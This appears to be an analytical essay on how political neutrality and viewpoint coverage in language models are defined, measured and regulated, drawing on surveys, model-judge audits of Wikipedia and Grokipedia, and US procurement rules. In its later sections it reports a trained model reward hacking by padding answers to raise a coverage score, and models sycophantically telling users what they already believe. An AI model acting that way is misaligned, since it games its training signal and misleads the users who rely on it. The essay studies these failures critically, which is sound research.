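The models' overall scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that represented exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.17. Crediting every group that at least one of the eight models represented would raise the score to only 0.69. A single answer is unlikely to score close to 1 when there are many groups, and the question about firing government workers had 19.

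In the weighted results, though, a model that represented only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3, did better, at 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are hard to satisfy because people with the same view don't always agree about whether an answer represents it.

The ranking also depended heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.36) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.22). On the questions about everyday values, DeepSeek V3 had the highest coverage (0.49) and o4-mini ranked seventh. A developer looking for the model with the widest coverage would therefore need to know what its users will ask.

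### Can a model predict these ratings?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict each participant's ratings on the political questions. The prompt included the participant's written view and examples of how they had rated other answers. The predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other ratings did almost as well, with an average error of 0.70.

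The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and predicted scores, where 1 would mean the same order. The test behind this figure replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. Comparing all eight predicted scores listed in the paper with the human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first in Gemini's predictions and seventh in the human ratings. The predictions may be good enough to discard weak versions of a model during development, but they can't yet replace a survey.

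Grimmer drew a similar conclusion about perceived slant. Fox Business quotes him as saying that models could produce more neutral answers when asked but couldn't assess bias the way the respondents did.

### Why wide coverage can look like bias

Seven models appear in both the coverage study and the perceived-slant study. On the 15 political questions the two studies share, models with higher coverage tended to have a stronger perceived slant towards the Democrats (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one could easily be due to chance.

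Still, there are good reasons to expect this pattern. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views, and that one that includes several views may seem more biased by comparison.

The threshold of 4 could also produce the pattern. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about gun control. A one-sided answer gets an average rating of 5 from one group and 1 from the other, so its coverage is 0.5. A balanced answer gets 3.5 from both groups, so its coverage is zero. The one-sided answer has higher coverage and will also look more slanted.

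Something like this may have happened with o4-mini on climate policy. It represented only one of four groups, but that group contained 80% of the participants, and the paper describes its answer as representing only the majority view in favour of regulation. Most other models represented either no group or one with 5% of participants. A high score can therefore come from including many views or from taking one side very clearly, so anyone using the measure would need to check which groups a model represented as well as how many.

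### Equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose a definition that asks for the approval of both sides at once. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that answer y receives from each side. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

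y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

They call this *maximum equal approval*. If the possible answers vary smoothly and each side prefers some of them, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so they choose the best of those.

The study covered 20 American issues with 7,434 participants. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged on either side. They collected eight answers to each question, five of which were the default replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced answer that gave both sides a short paragraph of equal length and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs.

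Participants gave their own position on four issues and then rated one answer on each. "Strongly disagree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response" counted as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore lies between "neither" and "agree", and doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. The averages over all 20 issues were as follows:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on frontier | Issues with maximum equal approval |
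|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

Grok's default answers and the balanced answers have the same small gap of 0.01 between the two sides. But the balanced answers score 0.08 higher with both sides, so neither side has a reason to prefer Grok's. The frontier condition excludes answers that both sides like less than an available alternative, and Grok met it on only one of the 20 issues. Without this condition, a reply that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. GPT's default answers met the condition on 15 of the 20 issues, but liberals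 liked them much more than conservatives did.

Grok's average gap is small, but its gaps on some issues are larger. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and basic income, and conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy.

The averages in the table are fairly reliable because each combines thousands of ratings, but the choice of a winner on a single issue is less reliable. Each kind of answer had about 186 ratings per issue, or about 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, or one step on the scale, the gap between the sides has a standard error of nearly 0.04. Two answers with gaps of 0.01 and 0.04 could easily swap ranks in a repeat of the survey.

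### What equality asks of each side

Both sides preferred answers that argued their own case. When the answers were balanced, average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that a balanced chatbot could keep its users. People also found the balanced answers about as fair as those that agreed with them. Their agreement with the fairness statement fell by no more than 2% on average.

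The loss was much greater on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant, for example, wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides. Conservatives may also have found their paragraph on abortion weak, since equal paragraphs don't guarantee equally good arguments. But that paragraph was a shortened version of the conservative answer, and conservatives rated conservative answers highly on average.

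Under this definition, one side can also lose a lot of approval so that the other gains very little. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with both sides, and another scores 0.80 with one side and 0.59 with the other. Both are on the frontier, but only the first satisfies the equal-approval rule. Stray and colleagues defend equality with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position in society. But someone who didn't know which side they would be on might sensibly choose the second answer, since they would have an even chance of gaining 0.20 or losing 0.01.

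The sides count equally even when one is much smaller. If 80% of people favour a policy and 20% oppose it, each opponent's rating has four times the influence of each supporter's. Stray and colleagues see this as useful protection for minorities, who often have less power. Equal weighting also makes it important to decide which groups qualify as a side.

They suggest basing that decision on group size. An answer with room for k positions should represent the view of any group that broadly agrees on the issue and makes up at least 1/k of the population. With room for five positions, a group would need at least 20% of the population, so the one-person groups in the coverage study would not qualify.

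### Approval is not accuracy

The main objection to these measures is that people can approve of something false. When asked in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, Gemini responded that it was up to each person to decide. Hall uses the case in *AI's Political Architecture* to argue that neutrality and truth are different goals. According to Harrison, Hall also accepts that what users consider neutral may not be correct.

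Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, and researchers test four answers on people who accept the science and people who reject it. The scores are invented:

| Answer | People who accept the science | People who reject it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the finding plainly | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| States the finding and answers sceptics' objections | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
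| Says that scientists are evenly divided | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Denies that human activity warms the climate | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

All four answers are on the frontier, because switching from one to another raises approval on one side only by lowering it on the other. The rule selects the third answer, which gets a perfect score but is false. This false balance arises because one side is wrong and the rule gives both sides' approval equal weight.

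Stray and colleagues recognise the problem and limited their study to disputes about values partly because of it. They also argue that people will object to misleading arguments, so an answer that misleads should lose approval from the side that knows better. The rule would then favour more accurate answers. They cite research suggesting that political motives help groups of people check facts.

In the example, the reply works only if the people who accept the science object strongly enough to lower their approval of the false answer from 0.55 to below 0.30. The gap would then exceed 0.25, and the rule would choose the second answer. Stray and colleagues also consider a version of the rule that picks the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. Under that version, a fall to just below 0.50 would be enough. On the study's value questions, the two versions selected each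 kind of answer about equally often, but on a factual question the choice between them could determine whether the model says something true.

The reply also depends on people noticing that an answer is misleading. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at this, though they heard only one side and might have done better if they had also heard an opposing argument. But if both sides share a mistake, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains, nobody will object to an answer that repeats it.

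Asking people whether an answer is accurate might not help much. Participants rated each answer and the model behind it on seven statements, including whether the answer was fair, whether it included their view and whether they could trust the AI, and the ratings rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues note that earlier research on news found the same pattern in judgements of accuracy, fairness and honesty, which all seem to reflect one general impression. A reader who dislikes an answer will tend to rate it lower on every question.

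Participants' comments also suggest that they paid more attention to tone than to evidence. Of the comments from people who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised its respectful and neutral tone, 13% its accuracy and 3% its use of evidence. A language model sorted the comments, and the answers, at 150 words or fewer, may have contained little evidence to praise. Still, high approval of these answers is very weak evidence that their claims were true.

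Stray and colleagues add that most controversial questions involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe. This is often true, but it also means that their value questions contain factual claims. For example, whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 is partly a question about jobs. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to write each side's case with its arguments stated as facts, then combine shortened versions into the balanced answer. An answer produced this way could contradict itself about whether the increase will eliminate jobs, and both sides might still approve of it.

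Researchers could test the reply with existing materials by running the same survey on factual questions with known answers, including some misleading replies, and checking whether the rule selects an accurate one. Stray and colleagues leave this to future work. Hall and his colleagues also plan to study questions where the facts are clear, and Hall thinks readers may see a plain statement of fact as biased.

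Until someone runs such a test, a developer could check answers for accuracy and apply the equal-approval rule only to those that pass. In the climate example, this would leave the two accurate answers, and the developer would use the rule to choose the one that responds to the sceptics' objections. This approach would also work for abortion if the check covered only medical and legal claims. Economists disagree about how the minimum wage affects jobs, so the check could remove an answer that misreports the studies but couldn't determine which side's prediction is correct.

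## What happens when a neutrality measure becomes a target

AI companies now publish neutrality scores, and US government agencies can ask for them before buying a language model. A developer with a contract at stake has a reason to raise its score, whether or not the model's answers about the minimum wage or abortion become fairer. The harm depends on how well the score measured fairness to begin with and how easily the developer can raise it without making the answers fairer.

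### Does the number measure the idea?

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or neutrality. A measure has construct validity if its numbers reflect the construct it is named after. Annual income has little validity as a measure of wealth, for example, because it would rank a newly qualified surgeon with large debts above a retired landowner.

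Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this idea into research on algorithms with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They treat fairness as an essentially contested concept, so two people who disagree about whether a system is fair may be measuring different things. Researchers therefore can't validate a neutrality score by comparing it with the true amount of neutrality, but they can check whether two measures meant to capture the same thing agree, and whether a score changes when only an irrelevant detail does.

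Stance tests have done badly on such checks. OpenAI's model came out at opposite extremes in the Washington Post's test and the Swedish one, although the versions differed. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, write this kind of problem as a sum:

observed difference = difference in the trait + effect of the method + random error.

Here the trait is political balance, and the method includes the choice of questions and the 30-word limit. Anyone who ranks models by a single score assumes that the method has no effect.

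### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers will spend more time preparing students for the test, and scores may rise faster than learning does.

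Even if nobody tries to cheat, selection alone can produce a mild version of this. Suppose a neutrality score is the sum of two unrelated measures, how fairly a model treats each side and how soothing its tone is, and both have the same distribution across versions of the model. If a developer makes 100 versions and releases the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead over a typical version will come from tone. Training on the score can make this worse, because a soothing tone is probably easier to learn than how to summarize the research on minimum wages fairly.

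### Whose left and whose centre?

Many neutrality tests place answers on a line from left to right, but some disputes divide people within the left and within the right. An answer about tariffs could include one Democratic and one Republican argument for them and leave out the free traders in both parties.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, show how much a single axis can miss. They compared Wikipedia's articles about politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. Four language models rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then related these ratings to nine positions of the politician's party, including its economic policy and its support for LGBT equality. Experts had coded these positions, so the language models did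 not also decide who counted as right-wing.

Wikipedia's ratings were not significantly related to parties' economic policy, so a test on that axis alone would have found no lean. But the judges rated its articles more favourably when the politician's party supported LGBT equality or immigration. In Grokipedia, ratings rose by 0.221 for each standard deviation towards the economic right and fell by 0.095 for each standard deviation towards LGBT equality. A politician whose party was one standard deviation to the economic right would gain about 0.32 if the party was equally far below average on LGBT equality, but only 0.13 if it was equally far above. A single left-right score would hide that difference.

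The middle of the scale is also a choice, because the midpoint between parties differs from country to country. For example, parties in two countries might be placed on a scale from 0 to 10 by how much of health care they think the state should pay for. In one country, the two main parties stand at 3 and 9, so the midpoint is 6. In the other, they stand at 7 and 9, so a model that always takes the first country's midpoint would be outside the range of party opinion there.

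### Who lists the reasonable views?

A coverage score needs a list of the views an answer ought to include. A survey can supply only the views its participants hold and are willing to express. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) instead used a large collection of views written by a language model and reviewed by people in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They acknowledge that the collection may favour the values of majority groups.

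They also wanted at least five distinct views on every situation. Where a list had only three or four, another language model wrote the rest. This happened for 3,284 of the final 30,781 situations, or about one in nine. One of the situations is playing video games when there is no work to do, and it is hard to imagine five distinct views on that. Models may be poor at noticing when they have listed too many views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains.

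A list can also leave out views that deserve consideration. Fu and colleagues aim to cover the "Overton window", the range of views that a society accepts at a given time, and they note that it shifts. In most countries, a list made in 1950 would have left out the view that same-sex couples should be able to marry. A developer who trained a model on that list would not have rewarded it for mentioning that view, and the model's users would have been less likely to come across the idea.

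The list also depends on whose views the developer looks for. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 studies and found four that met their criteria for testing coverage. All four tested coverage for a population as a whole, and none separately tested coverage of the views within a particular country or subgroup. A list that represents Americans in general may omit a position common among recent immigrants. Surveying smaller groups would help, but the estimates become less certain with fewer respondents.

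### Four models judge two encyclopedias

The encyclopedia audit is also a good test of model judges. Vlahos and colleagues started with 9,752 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, and kept the 1,394 who had suitable English articles in both encyclopedias. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4, the model behind Grokipedia.

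The prompt defined neutrality in eight parts, adapted from Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article should present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, take no side, use factual rather than persuasive language, separate facts from opinions, and keep an impartial tone. It should not exaggerate fringe views, state seriously contested claims as facts, or use judgemental language.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
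|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.1% |

All four judges rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, by an average of 9 percentage points, or 6 without Claude. Most of the non-neutral ratings were favourable to the politician, especially in Grokipedia. But the judges differed from each other far more than the encyclopedias did. All four gave the same rating only 24% of the time, although their ratings were seldom more than one step apart. xAI could advertise a neutrality score of 84% for Grokipedia by choosing DeepSeek as the judge, while a critic could report 15% by choosing Claude.

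Grok did not favour Grokipedia, although one might expect a model to favour its own writing. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias is in the articles and not in the judges. The result does count against simple favouritism, but Grok's judgments showed the smallest difference between the encyclopedias, and the four judges are not fully independent.

Because each judge read one article at a time, the judges could also spot loaded language more easily than omissions. A calm biography that left out a minister's conviction for bribery could pass as neutral unless the judge happened to know about it. An accurate article that described the conviction at length might look biased against the minister. The ratings may therefore reflect tone more than the fair and proportionate coverage that the definition requires.

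Vlahos and colleagues tested whether a definition taken from Wikipedia had favoured Wikipedia by removing it from the prompt and having the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. The judges gave the same rating 86% of the time and a rating in the same direction 94% of the time. The researchers conclude that the definition did not produce the result.

That is more reassuring about the prompt's wording than about the definition of neutrality behind it. All four models were almost certainly trained on Wikipedia and may apply its idea of neutrality without being told to. A stronger test would give them a rival definition, such as one requiring equal space for praise and criticism. The audit also had no human ratings to compare with the models', as the researchers acknowledge. It therefore shows what the four models rate as neutral, but not whether readers would agree.

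### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues went a step further and trained models on a coverage score. Their models write a list of perspectives followed by a summary. A small program compares each perspective with the reference list and pairs them off, so that two versions of one view can't both count. The reward is then the sum of three parts:

- up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views that the answer covers
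- up to 0.3 points for the share of its perspectives that are distinct
- up to 0.2 points for following the required format.

When Fu and colleagues trained the model without the reward for distinct perspectives, its answers kept getting longer. They describe this as reward hacking, because the model raised coverage by lengthening its answers instead of adding new ideas. Including the reward stopped the growth and raised the share of distinct perspectives from about 91% to 98% on situations with five reference views, with no loss of coverage. But when the two rewards had equal weight, the coverage result fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

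The reward still creates some odd incentives. An answer earns the full 1.5 points once it covers 80% of the reference views, so if there are five, covering the fifth adds nothing to the score. The model may learn to leave out whichever view is hardest to state. There is also no penalty for adding a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it is distinct. In one example, a trained model gave ten perspectives on playing video games when there is no work to do, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society.

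The size of the improvement depends on the test. On the researchers' own test, which draws on the same collection as the training data, a trained model from the Qwen family easily beat GPT-5.4. On an adjusted version of the survey-based benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, it came slightly behind:

| Model | Researchers' own test | Adjusted survey benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
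| Qwen3-8B, after coverage training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The model's score rose on both tests, so the training did more than teach it to pass one of them. But the model beat GPT-5.4 only on the test closest to the training target, as Goodhart's law would predict.

Fu and colleagues changed the instructions for the model that judges answers in the survey benchmark. The original instructions were to predict whether a particular person would feel that the whole answer represented their view, and the researchers found that this often favoured an answer with a single stance. The new instructions were to judge whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the person's view. The change affected only this evaluation, not the training reward.

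The new instructions suit answers that cover several views, but they don't measure what the benchmark's human ratings recorded, which was whether people felt represented. Someone who finds their view in the seventh sentence of a long list may not feel represented. Fu and colleagues rightly call the result an adjusted evaluation instead of a replacement for the original. Wider coverage may also reduce perceived neutrality, given the weak negative relationship between the two in the earlier survey.

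### When the user has already taken a side

A developer's model can also do well on a neutrality test because the test is simpler than real use. Many tests use questions that don't reveal what the user thinks, but people often tell a chatbot their opinion before asking for its own. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split people's online replies into separate claims and measured how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically when the model was given the user's belief.

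In a hypothetical example, a model might cover five of six views on abortion when it knows nothing about the user, but only two after the user has taken a side. If 40% of users reveal their position, average coverage in real use will be 63%, not the 83% measured in a test without user information, and the users who have already made up their minds will see the fewest opposing arguments.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model could express every major view across its conversations while giving each user only the view that user already holds. An average over all users can hide this. The paper attributes this tendency partly to training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

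*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a test for flattery in which each of two people describes the same quarrel to a model. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is flattering its users. Withholding judgment can also mislead. If someone announces a plan that could hurt another person and the model discusses it without judging it, the user may take that as approval, according to the paper. A developer who trained a model to avoid verdicts could therefore improve its neutrality score while the model still influenced what people do.

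### A government's definition of neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

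The order gives real examples of the faults it is meant to prevent, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images. But the truth-seeking principle would already cover such errors. The neutrality principle names only one ideology, DEI, and the order's description of it includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, the model has to use the concept to describe the research accurately. The two principles can conflict here, and the order doesn't say which takes priority.

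The rule is narrower than the language around it. It forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so it mostly concerns their intent rather than the effects. It also allows such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can comply by disclosing the model's standing instructions, evaluations or other documents, so an openly partial system might qualify.

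*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies guidance on carrying out the order. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

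In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets companies grade themselves on tests they can tailor their models to. She also complains that user reports go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. That is only partly right, because the guidance also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations. Her complaint about enforcement is harder to answer, because a neutrality rule will not be neutral in practice if officials enforce it only against companies they dislike. She writes that a coalition including her own organisation warned the government about conspiratorial answers from Grok, but that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok.

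The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, then drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March version let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. It dropped the order's exception for judgements that users ask for or can find out about. It also barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, which would rule out refusal as a way of staying neutral.

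A June revision removed the reference to DEI but kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" (Crowell & Moring (2026), *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the neutrality principles (Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued a final clause at the start of October, with some changes that industry groups had requested. It took effect on 19 October (Robles (2026), *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

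### What companies promise

Companies also write their own standards, partly in response to this pressure. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, notes that White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes this test if it can describe a position so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

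Outsiders can run the Ideological Turing Test, which is an advantage over most company standards. A tester could show opponents of abortion several essays against it, some by real opponents and some by Claude, and see whether they can tell which ones Claude wrote. Like the paired prompts, though, the test would not catch a model that takes a side when asked a neutral question.

Neither a company nor a government should be the only judge of whether a model is neutral. A company knows its model better than any government does, and its standard can cover matters that a law should probably leave alone. But the company can rewrite that standard at any time, and it usually designs the test and reports the score. A government can force companies to disclose more, but it is a party to many of the disputes. For example, an administration that defends its own tariffs has an interest in a model's answers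 about tariffs.

### One trusted system or many partial ones?

One response to these problems is to let people choose among openly partial systems, as they do with newspapers, instead of looking for a neutral one. Nobody would have to define neutrality for everyone. A conservative system and a socialist system could each present the best case for its side, and the developers of each would have a motive to expose what the other left out. This would also limit the damage from any one system's errors or owner.

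A single trusted system has different advantages. Every user would see the main arguments on both sides without seeking out a rival system, and people who disagreed about abortion would at least start from the same account of the medical facts. One system would also be easier to audit.

The choice between neutral and partial systems depends heavily on whether people would use more than one. If only one user in ten consults a rival system, the other nine will see one side, probably the one they already support. Partial systems also need accurate labels. Gab's supposedly conservative Arya often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test. xAI promoted Grokipedia as the more neutral encyclopedia, but all four judges, including xAI's own, disagreed with that claim.

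Systems that favor one viewpoint may not stay separate. Vlahos and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT has used Grokipedia as a source, and note that developers might train future models on its articles. A user who avoided Grokipedia could still receive its claims from a chatbot, without the Grokipedia label.

Several independent systems that each try to treat the main positions fairly would keep most of the benefits of both arrangements. Their occasional disagreements would help reveal errors, and a user who consulted only one would still see more than one side. Openly partial systems could exist alongside them for people who want the strongest case for a position. A government office, whose users can't switch to another provider, has a stronger duty to use a system that takes no side on disputed values.

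### Making the score harder to game

Reporting several measures makes them harder to game because a trick that raises one score often lowers another. A padded list of perspectives may raise coverage, but readers will probably approve of it less. A bland answer may please both sides while covering few views. Fu and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their second reward stopped the padding.

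Sakhawat and colleagues suggest measuring several traits, each by several methods. A tester could ask a question about abortion, then reword it, translate it, and ask it again after the user has taken a side. If the model is balanced only under the original wording, its score reflects the test more than the model. Evaluators still have to choose an axis, because the framework leaves the meaning of each axis to them. Measures that all rely on one model judge will share its weaknesses. If a company combines the measures into a single number, it creates a new target, so it should publish them separately.

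Publishing the prompts lets outsiders find loaded wording, but it also lets developers train on them, which is a known problem with other benchmarks. Sakhawat and colleagues cite a study in which models could guess hidden answer options from a well-known test more than half the time, apparently because the questions were in their training data. The secret benchmarks in the March contract clause would avoid this, but vendors could not tell whether the benchmarks were biased. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition and the judge's instructions from the start, keep the prompts secret until the test is over, and then release them and write new ones.

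Human checks are the most direct way to find out whether a model judge measures what it should. If a judge agrees with people on about 80% of articles, a random sample of 250 would estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. For the encyclopedia audit, half the sample would be Grokipedia articles, which average about 6,500 words, so each reader would need more than 50 hours for those alone. The readers should come from different political sides, and the researchers should report each side's agreement with the judge separately, because an overall figure of 80% could combine 95% agreement with liberal readers and 65% with conservative readers.

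People also need a way to contest a result, since any definition of neutrality will contain mistakes. Under the June version of the contract clause, the government had to give a vendor written notice, explain the basis for its decision and allow time to fix the problem before the vendor became liable for the costs of ending a contract over neutrality. But people whose views a model misdescribes had no such right. Hickok recommends public reporting and independent evaluation, which would at least let users see whether others had the same complaint.

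A fuller right would let people challenge the standard as well as the score. A religious group could argue that a coverage test had left out its position on abortion, and the testers would have to add it or explain publicly why not. Organised campaigns could also use this right. Supporters of one position could submit ten versions of it, or a company could submit a view that helps its business but that hardly anyone holds. The testers might ask for evidence that a minimum share of the population holds each view, but they would then have to defend that minimum to the people whose views fell below it.
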